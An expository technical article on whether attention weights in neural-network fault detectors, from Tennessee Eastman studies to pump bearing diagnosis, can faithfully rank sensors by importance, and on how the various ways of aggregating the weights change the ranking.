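# Attention weights as explanations of sensor importance in fault detection

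## Sensors, faults and what "important" can mean

Fault detection means noticing from measurements that a machine or an industrial plant has left its normal condition. A modern plant can have hundreds of sensors, more than an operator can watch at once. Engineers have long used statistical methods to detect faults, and they now often use neural networks, which learn from past recordings to recognize normal or faulty operation. Many of these networks contain attention layers, which give each part of their input a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, and mix the parts in those proportions. The weights are easy to extract and plot, and researchers often interpret them as a ranking of the sensors by importance. Whether that interpretation is sound depends partly on how the network uses the weights and partly on what "importance" means.

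### Recordings and fault tasks

A recording from several sensors is a table in which each row is a time step and each column is a channel, the stream of readings from one sensor. Networks rarely process the whole table at once. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues cut it into overlapping windows, each holding all the channels for a short run of time steps. In three of their five set-ups, a window has 50 rows and the next starts 25 rows later. With a reading every three minutes, each window covers two and a half hours of plant history.

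The output depends on the task. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property of a system from its acceptable condition. A failure is more serious because the system permanently loses its ability to perform a required function. Fault detection establishes that a fault is present and records when it was detected. Fault diagnosis also determines the fault's kind, size and location. Predicting remaining useful life is a separate task whose output is the estimated number of hours or operating cycles before a component fails.

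Papers on neural networks tend to use "diagnosis" more narrowly than the glossary does. Their networks usually pick one fault type from a fixed list, and they identify the fault's location only if the list entries include it. A sensor ranking is specific to one task, because a channel that helps detect a fault may not help distinguish it from other faults.

### Attention in one formula

Suppose an attention layer works on *n* tokens, a token being whatever unit the designer chose: a time step, a stretch of signal or a whole channel. For each token the network computes a score $e_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, which is a learned representation of the token's content. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, and the output $o$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

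$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network recomputes the scores for every window, so the weights change with the input.

In a Transformer, a type of network built mainly from attention layers, each score comes from comparing two more learned vectors, a query that represents the information sought and a key that represents the information a token provides. The standard score is their dot product divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Every token has its own query, so a layer produces a table of weights, and an author who wants one number per sensor has to decide how to condense it.

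Labbaf-Khaniki, Manthouri and Ajami (2024), in *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection*, describe attention as particularly useful for identifying the sensor readings most relevant to a fault. They evaluated their model with measures such as accuracy and false alarm rate, which assess the fault labels but not whether attention identifies the relevant readings. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed fault detectors that treat sensors as nodes of a graph. Most of the papers never compared the learned connections with an explicit list of known ones.

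A common alternative to attention weights is a gradient-based importance score, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a very small change in a channel's readings.

### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Much of the evidence on sensor rankings comes from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Downs and Vogel (1993) published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* for the study of process control. In the simulated plant, gases react to form two liquid products, and the reactions give off heat. The main equipment is a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. The original model has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other adjustable settings. Fault-detection studies generally leave out one setting, the speed of the reactor's agitator, and use the other 52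 variables: 22 continuous measurements, 19 chemical analyses that arrive every 6 to 15 minutes, and 11 settings. Some of the "sensors" in a ranking are therefore valve positions, which a controller sets.

The simulator comes with 20 standard fault types.

| Faults | Kind of change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Step | Feed composition, temperature or supply; temperature of the incoming cooling water for the reactor (4) and the condenser (5) |
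| 8–12 | Random variation | Feed composition or temperature; temperature of the incoming cooling water for the reactor (11) and the condenser (12) |
| 13 | Slow drift | Reaction kinetics |
| 14–15 | Sticking | Cooling-water valve of the reactor (14) and the condenser (15) |
| 16–20 | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Some studies add a 21st fault type, in which one feed valve stays stuck at its usual position. In the standard test runs, the plant operates normally for 8 hours and then has the fault for 40. The experimenter knows exactly when the fault began and, for the first 15 types, what it was. Such information is rare with data from real machines.

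Faults 3, 9 and 15 leave so little trace that many researchers exclude them, which greatly changes the averages. Chiang and Braatz (2003), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, reported that their method missed 14.4 percent of faulty samples across all faults but only 2.9 percent without those three. Results may also transfer poorly to working plants. According to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), which tests detectors on data from a pilot-scale distillation column, simulators of this kind fail to capture the noise, operational complexity and irregular faults of real plants.

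### One cooling fault, three questions

In Fault 4, the reactor's cooling water suddenly arrives warmer than usual, and the reactor starts to heat up. A control loop then opens the cooling-water valve further, and the extra flow carries the heat away. The reactor temperature soon returns to its setpoint, but the valve stays in its new position. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists the normal values as 120.40 °C for the reactor temperature and 41.106 for the cooling-water variable. Of these two, only the cooling-water variable still differs from its normal value once the loop has settled.

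Feedback control normally shifts the signature of a fault from the measurement it holds steady to the control effort needed to hold it there. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) explain in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* that this happens because the controller counteracts every deviation.

An engineer looking at a sensor ranking for this fault might want to know what physically failed, which channels carry information about the fault, or what this model relies on, and these questions have different answers.

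The root cause is a failure in the supply of cold water. None of the 52 channels measures the temperature of the incoming water, so no ranking of channels can put the root cause first. Researchers have to use a stand-in, and they choose different ones. *Root-KGD* (2024), a diagnosis method that combines plant data with a graph of how the equipment connects, names the cooling-water flow as the "root cause variable", although the flow is only responding to the warmer water. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019) ranks channels by how much the past of one helps to predict another. For a disturbance in the same water temperature, it ranks the temperature of the water leaving the reactor first, the reactor temperature second and the cooling-water flow third. The paper treats the outgoing water temperature as the measurement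 closest to the source. *Root-KGD* ranks that channel fifth among the variables, though its score is close to that of the flow (0.534 against 0.555). Both orderings are defensible, but an engineer who took either one literally would inspect something that was working properly.

In terms of information, the valve position is an excellent channel for detecting Fault 4 because it stays displaced for as long as the water stays warm, whereas the reactor temperature shows a brief bump at the start and then very little. But the valve is much less useful for identifying the cause. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated reactor in which deposits gradually build up and impede heat transfer. There too the cooling valve keeps opening, until it is fully open and the controller can no longer hold the temperature. An unusually open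 valve means that the reactor needs more coolant flow than before, which either warm water or a fouled surface could explain. To tell them apart, a model needs other channels or the shape of the change over time.

What a model relies on depends on that model and can differ from both of the other answers. Chiang and Braatz compared each channel's recent average, range and distribution with the normal ones, and this method detected every Fault 4 sample. On the same fault, the neural network of Ammar Khodja and colleagues had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. One likely reason is that their data preparation subtracts each channel's average over the window, which makes a valve that has settled in a new position look just like one that never moved. The recording contained the information, but the network could not use it, so a correct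 account of what this network relies on would have to leave out the valve's new position.

Even without such a step, training can leave a model relying on one of several equally good channels. Ammar Khodja and colleagues report that in the Tennessee Eastman data, the liquid level in the separator is almost perfectly correlated with the valve that drains it. A network could use either one and ignore the other with almost no loss of accuracy. The ignored channel would then get a low rank that accurately describes the network but is misleading about the plant.

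Fault 4 is arguably not even a fault. In IFAC's vocabulary, warm water is a disturbance, meaning an unknown input acting on the system. Lippi and colleagues compare how the plant responds to small test signals under different conditions. Their method finds no difference between Fault 4 and normal operation (p = 1.0) because the controller has compensated for the warm water, and they count this as a strength of the method. A model trained to identify Fault 4 should rank the channels differently from one trained to flag only changes in the plant's dynamics.

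### What engineers want the ranking for

The oldest reason for identifying important sensors is to direct inspection. Chiang and Braatz describe the aim as finding the variables most closely related to the origin of a fault, so that operators and engineers can concentrate on the part of the plant where it probably occurred and restore normal operation sooner. This requires identifying the root cause, or at least somewhere close to it.

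Deciding where to place sensors, or which ones to do without, depends on the information each one provides. Ammar Khodja and colleagues cut their 52 variables to 35 before training, dropping most of the slow chemical analyses and three other channels. They chose the channels by comparing each one's signal under every fault with its normal signal, without using attention weights. Using a trained model's ranking for this purpose is riskier because, when two channels duplicate each other, the one ranked low may be the backup an operator needs if the other breaks.

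An operator deciding whether to shut down a unit may also want to know whether the alarm is based on a trustworthy instrument or one that has been drifting for weeks. For this purpose, the ranking has to identify the sensors the model actually relied on. If it shows the reactor's pressure gauge when the alarm came from a faulty analyser, the operator has a reason to trust an unreliable alarm.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

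Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. They wrote about models that process language, but the distinction applies unchanged to this last problem. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. For example, a ranking that puts the cooling-water valve first for Fault 4 would convince a control engineer, but if the network actually detected the fault from the short bump in reactor temperature, the ranking is plausible but unfaithful.

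They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons. They also warn that an explanation can be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Similarly, a sensor ranking that looked odd whenever an alarm was false could help plant operators spot false alarms, even if it had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

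Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human opinions of the explanation nor human-provided correct answers. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, define faithfulness as the true reasoning behind a model's decision, but they test it by checking whether attention falls on the words a human reader would judge relevant, which measures plausibility. The equivalent for sensors is calling a ranking faithful because its top channels are the ones an engineer expected. Such agreement is still useful, since it bears on whether the ranking can help locate a fault. But evidence of what the model relies on has to come from the model, for instance from altering a channel and measuring the change in output.

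Jacovi and Goldberg list attention among the mechanisms that researchers have taken to be interpretable by design, and argue that this claim needs checking like any other. They also object to refuting a method with a single counterexample, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and for which kinds of input. On that view, a sensor ranking might be good enough for sticking valves but useless for slow drift in the same network.

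## How attention weights are turned into a sensor ranking

Attention weights can rank sensors only if each token stands for one sensor. In many networks, each token holds readings from all the sensors, so the weights rank time steps instead. Even when tokens match sensors, different ways of reducing the table of weights to one score per sensor can put different sensors first.

### Tokens made of time steps

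Most Transformers for time series build each token from all the readings taken at one moment, as Liu, Hu and colleagues explain in *iTransformer* (2024). Let $x_{t,c}$ be the reading of channel *c* at time *t*. In the first layer, leaving aside constant terms, the value vector for time *t* is a sum in which each channel's reading multiplies a learned vector $u_c$. The attention output is then

$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t \sum_c x_{t,c}\, u_c$$

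The weight $\alpha_t$ stands outside the inner sum, so it scales every channel at that moment by the same factor. Differences in importance between channels come from the readings and the vectors $u_c$, which a plot of attention weights doesn't show. Adding up the weights of all the tokens a channel appears in can't rank the channels either, because every channel's total would be exactly one. Liu and colleagues warn that mixing different physical quantities in a token can lead to "meaningless attention maps". *Mask2Cause* (2026), a method for learning which variables influence which, avoids such tokens because they make individual influences hard to isolate.

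Ding, Jia and colleagues (2021) presented an early Transformer for fault diagnosis in *A novel time–frequency Transformer based on self–attention mechanism*, and applied it to vibration recordings from rolling bearings. They converted each recording into an image showing the strength of each frequency at each of 224 moments, and made one token per moment. With several channels, they first joined the channels' spectra for each moment end to end. They added a classification token, which holds no readings of its own and gathers information from the other tokens. The network has six attention layers, each with eight heads (separate sets of attention weights). The classifier reads only the final state of the classification token.

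Ding and colleagues plotted the weights of the first and last layers, summed over the heads, for a bearing in normal condition and with each of six kinds of fault. In the first layer, the weights were almost the same for every condition. In the last layer, the largest weights fell on moments when the vibration was strong, which they took as a sign that the network concentrates on informative parts of the signal. Because the attention "works along the time direction", as they note, an engineer could use these weights to see when the signal was informative.

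The plots came from a single vibration channel. A second experiment used a three-axis accelerometer and reached an average accuracy of 99.97 percent. The same plot for that network would still have only one weight per moment, so it would not show which axis mattered.

Longer stretches of signal have the same problem if each stretch contains all the channels. If the designer divides each channel into stretches separately, the weights of a channel's stretches can be added up to give that channel a score, and the channels can be ranked by score.

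### One token per channel

iTransformer, the forecasting model of Liu and colleagues, turns the arrangement round. A small network converts the whole window of one channel into one token, so *N* channels give *N* tokens. With $q_i$ and $k_j$ as the tokens' queries and keys, each with *d* entries, the standard score gives these weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

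$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from channel *i*'s token to channel *j*'s. Each row of this *N* by *N* matrix sums to one, but a column can sum to anything from zero to *N*. *Uncertainty-Aware Joint Generative Modeling of Fault Event Sequences and Sensor Time Series* (2026) uses the same arrangement to anticipate faults in solar power plants. With 61 variables, one attention matrix has 3,721 entries.

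One way to get a score for channel *j* is to average its column, $s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{ij}$, which is the average weight it receives from all the tokens. If the network has a classification token, an author can instead take that token's row, $s_j = A_{\text{cls},j}$. These can disagree, as an invented example with three channels shows:

| Token giving the weight | Pressure | Temperature | Flow |
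|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Column average** | **0.40** | **0.23** | **0.37** |

Pressure ranks first and temperature last by column average, but in the row for flow, flow ranks first and pressure last. Each column also includes the channel's attention weight on itself, which an author might reasonably want to exclude. The remaining entries average 0.30 for pressure, 0.25 for temperature and 0.20 for flow, so flow drops from second place to last.

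The right choice depends on how the network produces its output. If the classifier averages all channels' final tokens, every row of the last layer counts equally and the column average is a natural summary. If it uses a classification token, only that token's row feeds the output directly. iTransformer has no classification token and forecasts each channel from that channel's own token. In the example, the flow row is the relevant one for the flow forecast, and all three rows are relevant for a detector that raises an alarm when any forecast is wrong.

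A high column average may also have little to do with faults. Liu and colleagues expect a token to give more weight to channels with which it is highly correlated. A pressure reading that rises and falls with many others could therefore receive more weight in many rows, even if it contained no information specific to the fault.

### Channel gates

A channel gate doesn't compare tokens. It computes one multiplier for each channel from a summary of all of them. The best-known version is the squeeze-and-excitation block, which comes from image recognition. The "squeeze" step averages each channel over the window, giving one number $z_c$ per channel. The "excitation" step passes these numbers through a small two-layer network and a sigmoid function, written σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each channel is then multiplied by its own gate value $g_c$:

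$$g = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0, W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_{t,c} = g_c\, x_{t,c}$$

The gate values already give one score per channel for that window. They don't have to sum to 1, so all of them could be close to 1, and the ranking would then depend on very small differences between them.

Some designers apply a softmax after the sigmoid, which limits how much the weights can differ. *RP-CATE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces self-attention with a gate of this kind in an industrial model that predicts a property of chemical compounds. The gate summarizes each feature by its maximum and its average, passes the two summaries through separate small networks, adds the results, and applies a sigmoid followed by a softmax. Because the softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1, the largest weight is always less than about 2.7 times the smallest. With ten features, none could get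 more than about 23 percent of the total weight. Nearly equal weights from this gate would therefore be weak evidence that the features matter equally.

For the weights to correspond to sensors, the network also has to keep the sensors separate until the gate. In a convolutional network, "channel" usually means a learned feature map, which may combine several sensors, and a gate deep in the network ranks those maps. Yang and colleagues place their gate after a recurrent layer that has already combined all the inputs, so its third weight need not correspond to the third input variable.

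Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, do this by giving each channel its own convolutional filters. Their network computes attention weights $\alpha_{c,t}$ across the channels within each time interval *t*, and a second set $\beta_t$ across the intervals. They multiply the two to score each channel in each interval. Adding up the products gives one score per channel:

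$$s_c = \sum_t \beta_t\, \alpha_{c,t}$$

Ignoring the interval weights when averaging the channel weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose that over two intervals, channel A has weights of 0.4 and 0.9, and channel B has weights of 0.6 and 0.1. The plain averages are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If the network gives the first interval a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the weighted averages are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

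### Attention along the edges of a graph

In a graph attention network for sensors, each sensor is a node and attends only to itself and the sensors connected to it. Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, compute the weight that sensor *i* gives to sensor *j* as follows:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[g_i \,;\, g_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\{i\}} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

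Here $g_i$ joins a learned summary of sensor *i*'s recent readings to a vector that the network learns for that sensor and keeps the same in every window. The semicolon means the two vectors are placed end to end, *a* is another learned vector, and LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers. $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of sensors connected to *i*.

The graph partly determines any sensor ranking before the attention layer is trained, because each sensor's attention weights cover only its neighbors in the graph. Ozgunay and colleagues build the graph from normal operating data by estimating how much one sensor's past values help predict another's. For the Tennessee Eastman Process, they keep roughly the top tenth of candidate neighbors for each sensor.

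The resulting weights belong to connections between sensors. One way to score a sensor is to add up the weights that other sensors give it, $s_j = \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_{ij}$, but a sensor with many outgoing connections then has more terms in its sum. The terms also differ in scale, because a sensor with one neighbour divides its attention between itself and that neighbour, for an average weight of 0.5, while a sensor with nine neighbours has an average weight of 0.1. Ozgunay and colleagues don't combine the weights into sensor scores. They rank connections and sets of connections instead, because a fault often changes how one quantity influences another while all the sensors keep working properly.

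The nodes in a graph are not always sensors. *Ensemble-Enhanced Graph Autoencoder with GAT and Transformer-Based Encoders for Robust Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses graph attention to classify bearing faults, but its nodes correspond to data points from a sensor, so ranking them would rank data points rather than sensors.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a forecasting model with two sets of weights that authors interpret as importance, one ranking variables and the other ranking time steps. It is unrelated to the bearing network of Ding and colleagues, which is also abbreviated TFT.

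The variable weights come from a part called the variable selection network, described in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019). At each time step, a separate small network processes each variable *j* into a vector $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$. Another network looks at all the variables together, $\Xi_t$, along with fixed information $c_s$ about the series, such as where it was recorded. A softmax turns its output into one weight per variable, and the model adds up the processed variables in those proportions:

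$$v_t = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\big), \qquad \tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

GRN stands for gated residual network, a small network with a gate that can reduce the network's effect and let the input through almost unchanged. Averaging $v_t^{(j)}$ over time steps and windows gives one score per variable. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Streamflow Prediction* (2023) interprets these weights as variable importance in river flow forecasts. If each sensor is a separate input variable, the averaged scores can be used to rank the sensors.

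The attention heads come after the sum has merged the variables into one vector per time step. *Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction* (2024), which uses the model for forecasting, describes the heads as working across the embeddings of different time steps. The heads' weights therefore have the same limitation as those of the bearing network.

What is unusual about these heads is that they share their value vectors. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head *h* has its own attention matrix $A_h$ and its own matrix $V_h$ of value vectors, and the layer combines the heads' outputs through learned matrices $W_h$. The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses one *V* and one *W* for all *m* heads. *Quantum Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) sets out both forms, which amount to

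$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{h=1}^{m} A_h V_h W_h \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m} A_h\Big) V W$$

When attention heads share values, the layer applies the average of their attention matrices. If each head has its own values, as in ordinary multi-head attention, no single matrix can replace the separate ones, so the average is only a summary. Even with shared values, the averaged weights apply to time steps, not sensors.

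*Boosted Enhanced Quantile Regression Neural Networks with Spatiotemporal Permutation Entropy* (Poland, 2025) describes a prognostics model that predicts faults in nine industrial electronic systems, each with 70 sensor channels. Before classification, the model estimates four quantiles for each channel, which describe the range of values the channel is likely to take. It then flattens the 70 by 4 table into a vector of 280 numbers for each time step. A classifier based on the Temporal Fusion Transformer receives the sequence of these vectors. The complete model predicts an abnormal state a week ahead with 81.17 percent accuracy.

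Poland writes that the shared-value heads produce weights that "directly reflect sensor-level feature importance". But the queries and keys come from the encoded time sequence, in which each element already combines all 70 channels. The weights can therefore show which time steps the classifier drew on, but they don't include a value for each sensor. Sharing the values across heads only makes the weights easier to combine. The variable selection network could have supplied a weight for each sensor, but Poland lists only an input embedding, gated residual networks, a recurrent encoder and decoder, and the attention heads as parts of the classifier. The model also calculates a risk score for each sensor from the quantiles and measures of how disordered the signals are. An engineer could rank the sensors by that score, but the ranking would not be based on attention.

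### Heads, layers and attention rollout

Averaging weights across ordinary attention heads can rank a channel first even if no individual head does. Suppose one head gives three channels weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The averages are 0.325, 0.35 and 0.325, so the second channel ranks first. Ranking channels by their highest weight in any head would put the second channel last. Summing over heads, as Ding and colleagues did, gives the same order as averaging.

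The choice of layer can matter more. A first layer like the one in the bearing network would give nearly the same ranking for every fault. When Liu and colleagues examined iTransformer on solar power data, they found that a shallow layer's attention matrix resembled the correlations between channels in the input window, while deeper layers gradually came to resemble the correlations in the future window being forecast. Weights in deeper layers are also harder to attribute to individual sensors, because channel *j*'s token has by then taken in information from other channels.

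Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start by averaging the heads of each layer *l* into one matrix $W^{(l)}$. A Transformer also has skip connections, which add a token's previous content to what it gathers by attention. Rollout assumes that each contributes half, using the identity matrix *I* for the skip connection, and then multiplies the matrices of all *L* layers:

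$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the share of final token *i* that rollout traces to input token *j*. Multiplying the matrices is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path between the two tokens, then adding the products for all paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates this with three tokens. An author still has to reduce *R* to one score per channel, by taking either the classification token's row or the column averages.

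For example, take the matrix for pressure, temperature and flow above as the first layer. Let a classification token enter in the second layer and give them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Going by the last layer alone, temperature comes first. After the allowance for skip connections, the first-layer rows are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for pressure, (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) for temperature and (0.05, 0.10, 0.85) for flow. The score for pressure is therefore

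$$0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.355$$

The same calculation gives 0.315 for temperature and 0.33 for flow. The skip connection in the second layer halves all three scores, which leaves their order unchanged. Temperature falls from first to last because much of its token's content came from the other channels, while little of theirs came from it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a language model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the predicted probability. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, they compared both with gradient-based scores, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. How much rollout improves on raw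 weights may therefore vary considerably between models.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), on image models, used rollout instead of the last layer or an average of layers because those treat each layer independently. Rollout doesn't suit every design, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did not apply it to a network that has no classification token and restricts attention to small regions of the image. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the whole matrix of links between input features in a regression model, but notes that rollout leaves out other parts of the Transformer. Rollout also doesn't change what each token represents, so in the bearing network it would still rank moments rather than sensors.

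### Windows, fault types and normal operation

All these methods give a score for one window, but authors usually want one ranking for a whole data set. An average over every window mostly reflects the most common condition. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.60 during a rare fault that accounts for 5 percent of the windows, and 0.10 the rest of the time. Its average is 0.125, so a channel with a constant weight of 0.15 ranks above it.

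Averaging within each fault type preserves such differences. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in light aircraft, did this with gradient-based scores and other alternatives to attention, but the same issue applies to attention weights. The main battery current scored very highly across all 19 fault types, so it would rank high in any overall average. But for oil cooler faults, one cylinder-head temperature sensor came first, with a score of 0.927. For a loose or damaged tie rod on an engine baffle, a neighbouring temperature sensor came first with 0.988, and the sensor that had led for the oil cooler scored 0.625. The study used 30 correctly classified samples of each fault type, so its rankings describe only the model's correct diagnoses, and the channels behind its mistakes could be different.

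Another option is to rank by the change from normal operation. A channel whose weight goes from 0.50 to 0.52 when a fault begins still has a large raw weight, but a channel that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 has changed more. Ozgunay and colleagues accept that attention may not faithfully explain a model's predictions, but argue that changes in it can still be a useful signal. They train a network on normal data and then retrain a copy on data from the fault period, keeping the graph and the fixed sensor vectors as they were. They run both versions on the fault period, average each connection's weight over time, and take the absolute difference:

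$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|\bar{\alpha}_{ij}^{\text{fault}} - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}^{\text{normal}}\right|$$

Both averages come from the same faulty data, so the difference between them measures what retraining changed. Comparing one network's attention weights before and after the fault began would instead measure how that network responded to the new readings. Retraining requires a fault that lasts long enough to learn from, and Ozgunay and colleagues assume faults are strong and persistent.

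The softmax complicates both kinds of difference. Because the weights must sum to one, a rise in one forces the others down. In the earlier example, where scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising only the first score to 3 changes the weights to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second weight falls by 0.13 although its score is unchanged, and an absolute difference counts that fall as a change in the second channel. Keeping the sign of the difference would at least separate the channels that gained weight from those that lost it. Comparing the scores before the softmax, relative to a fixed reference channel, would show that only the first score had changed.

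## Case studies where the ranking matched engineering knowledge

Authors often support an attention ranking by showing that it agrees with what engineers know about the machine. Three studies, of a pump, a simulated chemical plant and a fleet of army vehicles, report enough detail to judge how strongly this agreement supports the ranking.

### Why researchers rank sensors by attention

Attention weights require no extra computation because the network already computes them to produce its output. Some alternatives require a lot, such as KernelSHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by running the model on many partly masked copies of the input. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which compares explanations for models that predict the remaining life of aircraft engines, did not apply KernelSHAP to individual sensor readings because the computation grows with the cube of their number.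 Doubling the length of the window would multiply the computation by eight. Attention weights save much less computation over a simple gradient-based score, which needs roughly one more pass through the network.

Attention weights are part of the computation that the engineer wants explained, unlike an explanation fitted afterwards to the model's inputs and outputs.

Another advantage is that the ranking can change from window to window with the fault or the operating conditions, though in practice it may hardly change. In the industrial model built by Yang and colleagues, the weights stayed close to 0.41 for one feature and 0.29 for each of the other two across the plotted samples. The researchers consider this reasonable because the same formula links the features to the target in every sample. More variation is not necessarily better. *BioSync* (2026) describes a model that combines data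 from wearable sensors into a health score. Training settings that raised the standard deviation of its weights across people from about 0.02 to 0.09 also lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.874 to 0.769. The paper describes the weights as an allocation of attention and explicitly states that they are not contributions to the prediction or measures of sensor reliability.

Users of attention rankings tend to find them most persuasive when they agree with physical expectations. In *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026), the largest weights for five engines fell on the last five to ten of 30 operating cycles, when wear accelerates. The paper presents this as a principled explanation of each prediction for maintenance engineers. Those weights rank time steps, but there are similar results for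 sensors. For example, in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), a nuclear monitoring network gave a falsified sensor more weight than the others.

### A pump with two accelerometers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sensor Importance-Based Multi-Sensor Integration for Condition Monitoring of Rotating Machinery*, diagnosed bearing faults in a water pump from two accelerometers (vibration sensors). One was near the bearing at the motor's end of the shaft (the drive end), and the other was next to the bearing at the opposite end. The researchers drilled 3 mm holes in the inner or outer raceway, the surfaces that the bearing's rolling elements run between. They ran the pump at six speeds from 20 to 30 rotations per second. At each speed, they made one ten-second recording in normal condition and one with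 each kind of fault, then cut every recording into 100 windows.

Kim and colleagues trained the network on the slowest and fastest speeds and tested it on the four in between. It classified 99.5 percent of the test windows correctly, compared with 92.1 and 91.7 percent for two earlier attention-based networks. Because the network keeps the channels separate until a channel gate weights them, each gate weight corresponds to one sensor. The weights averaged 0.64 for the drive-end accelerometer and 0.36 for the other. Kim and colleagues consider this physically consistent, because the impacts from a fault are more prominent near the drive end, and they suggest that such results could guide sensor placement.

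They also compared the network's attention over time with the physics of bearings. A rolling element that passes over a hole produces a small impact, and the impacts repeat at a frequency that depends on which raceway has the hole:

$$f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right), \qquad f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of rolling elements, $f_r$ the number of shaft rotations per second, *d* the diameter of a rolling element, *D* the diameter of the circle on which their centers lie, and $\phi$ the contact angle. With eight rolling elements, 25 rotations per second and $(d/D)\cos\phi = 0.2$, a hole in the inner raceway would produce 120 impacts per second and one in the outer raceway 80.

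The researchers used attention rollout to trace weights back to 50 short stretches of signal in each window, and calculated the frequencies at which those weights rose and fell. For the inner-raceway fault, they found peaks at the expected frequency, and the peaks were higher in the drive-end channel. The outer-raceway fault also produced peaks at its expected frequency, but they were about equally high in both channels. Neither set of peaks appeared in normal operation, when the drive-end channel's weights mainly rose and fell as the impeller's four blades passed.

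This is stronger evidence than the gate weights alone, since the bearing's dimensions fix the expected frequencies and the peaks could have appeared elsewhere. But it concerns which moments within a channel get the most weight, while the sensor ranking comes from the gate. The peaks also have a simpler explanation. The impacts repeat at these frequencies, so any weights that rise with the strength of the vibration would show the same peaks, whether or not the classifier used those weights. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on an untrained network, which would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

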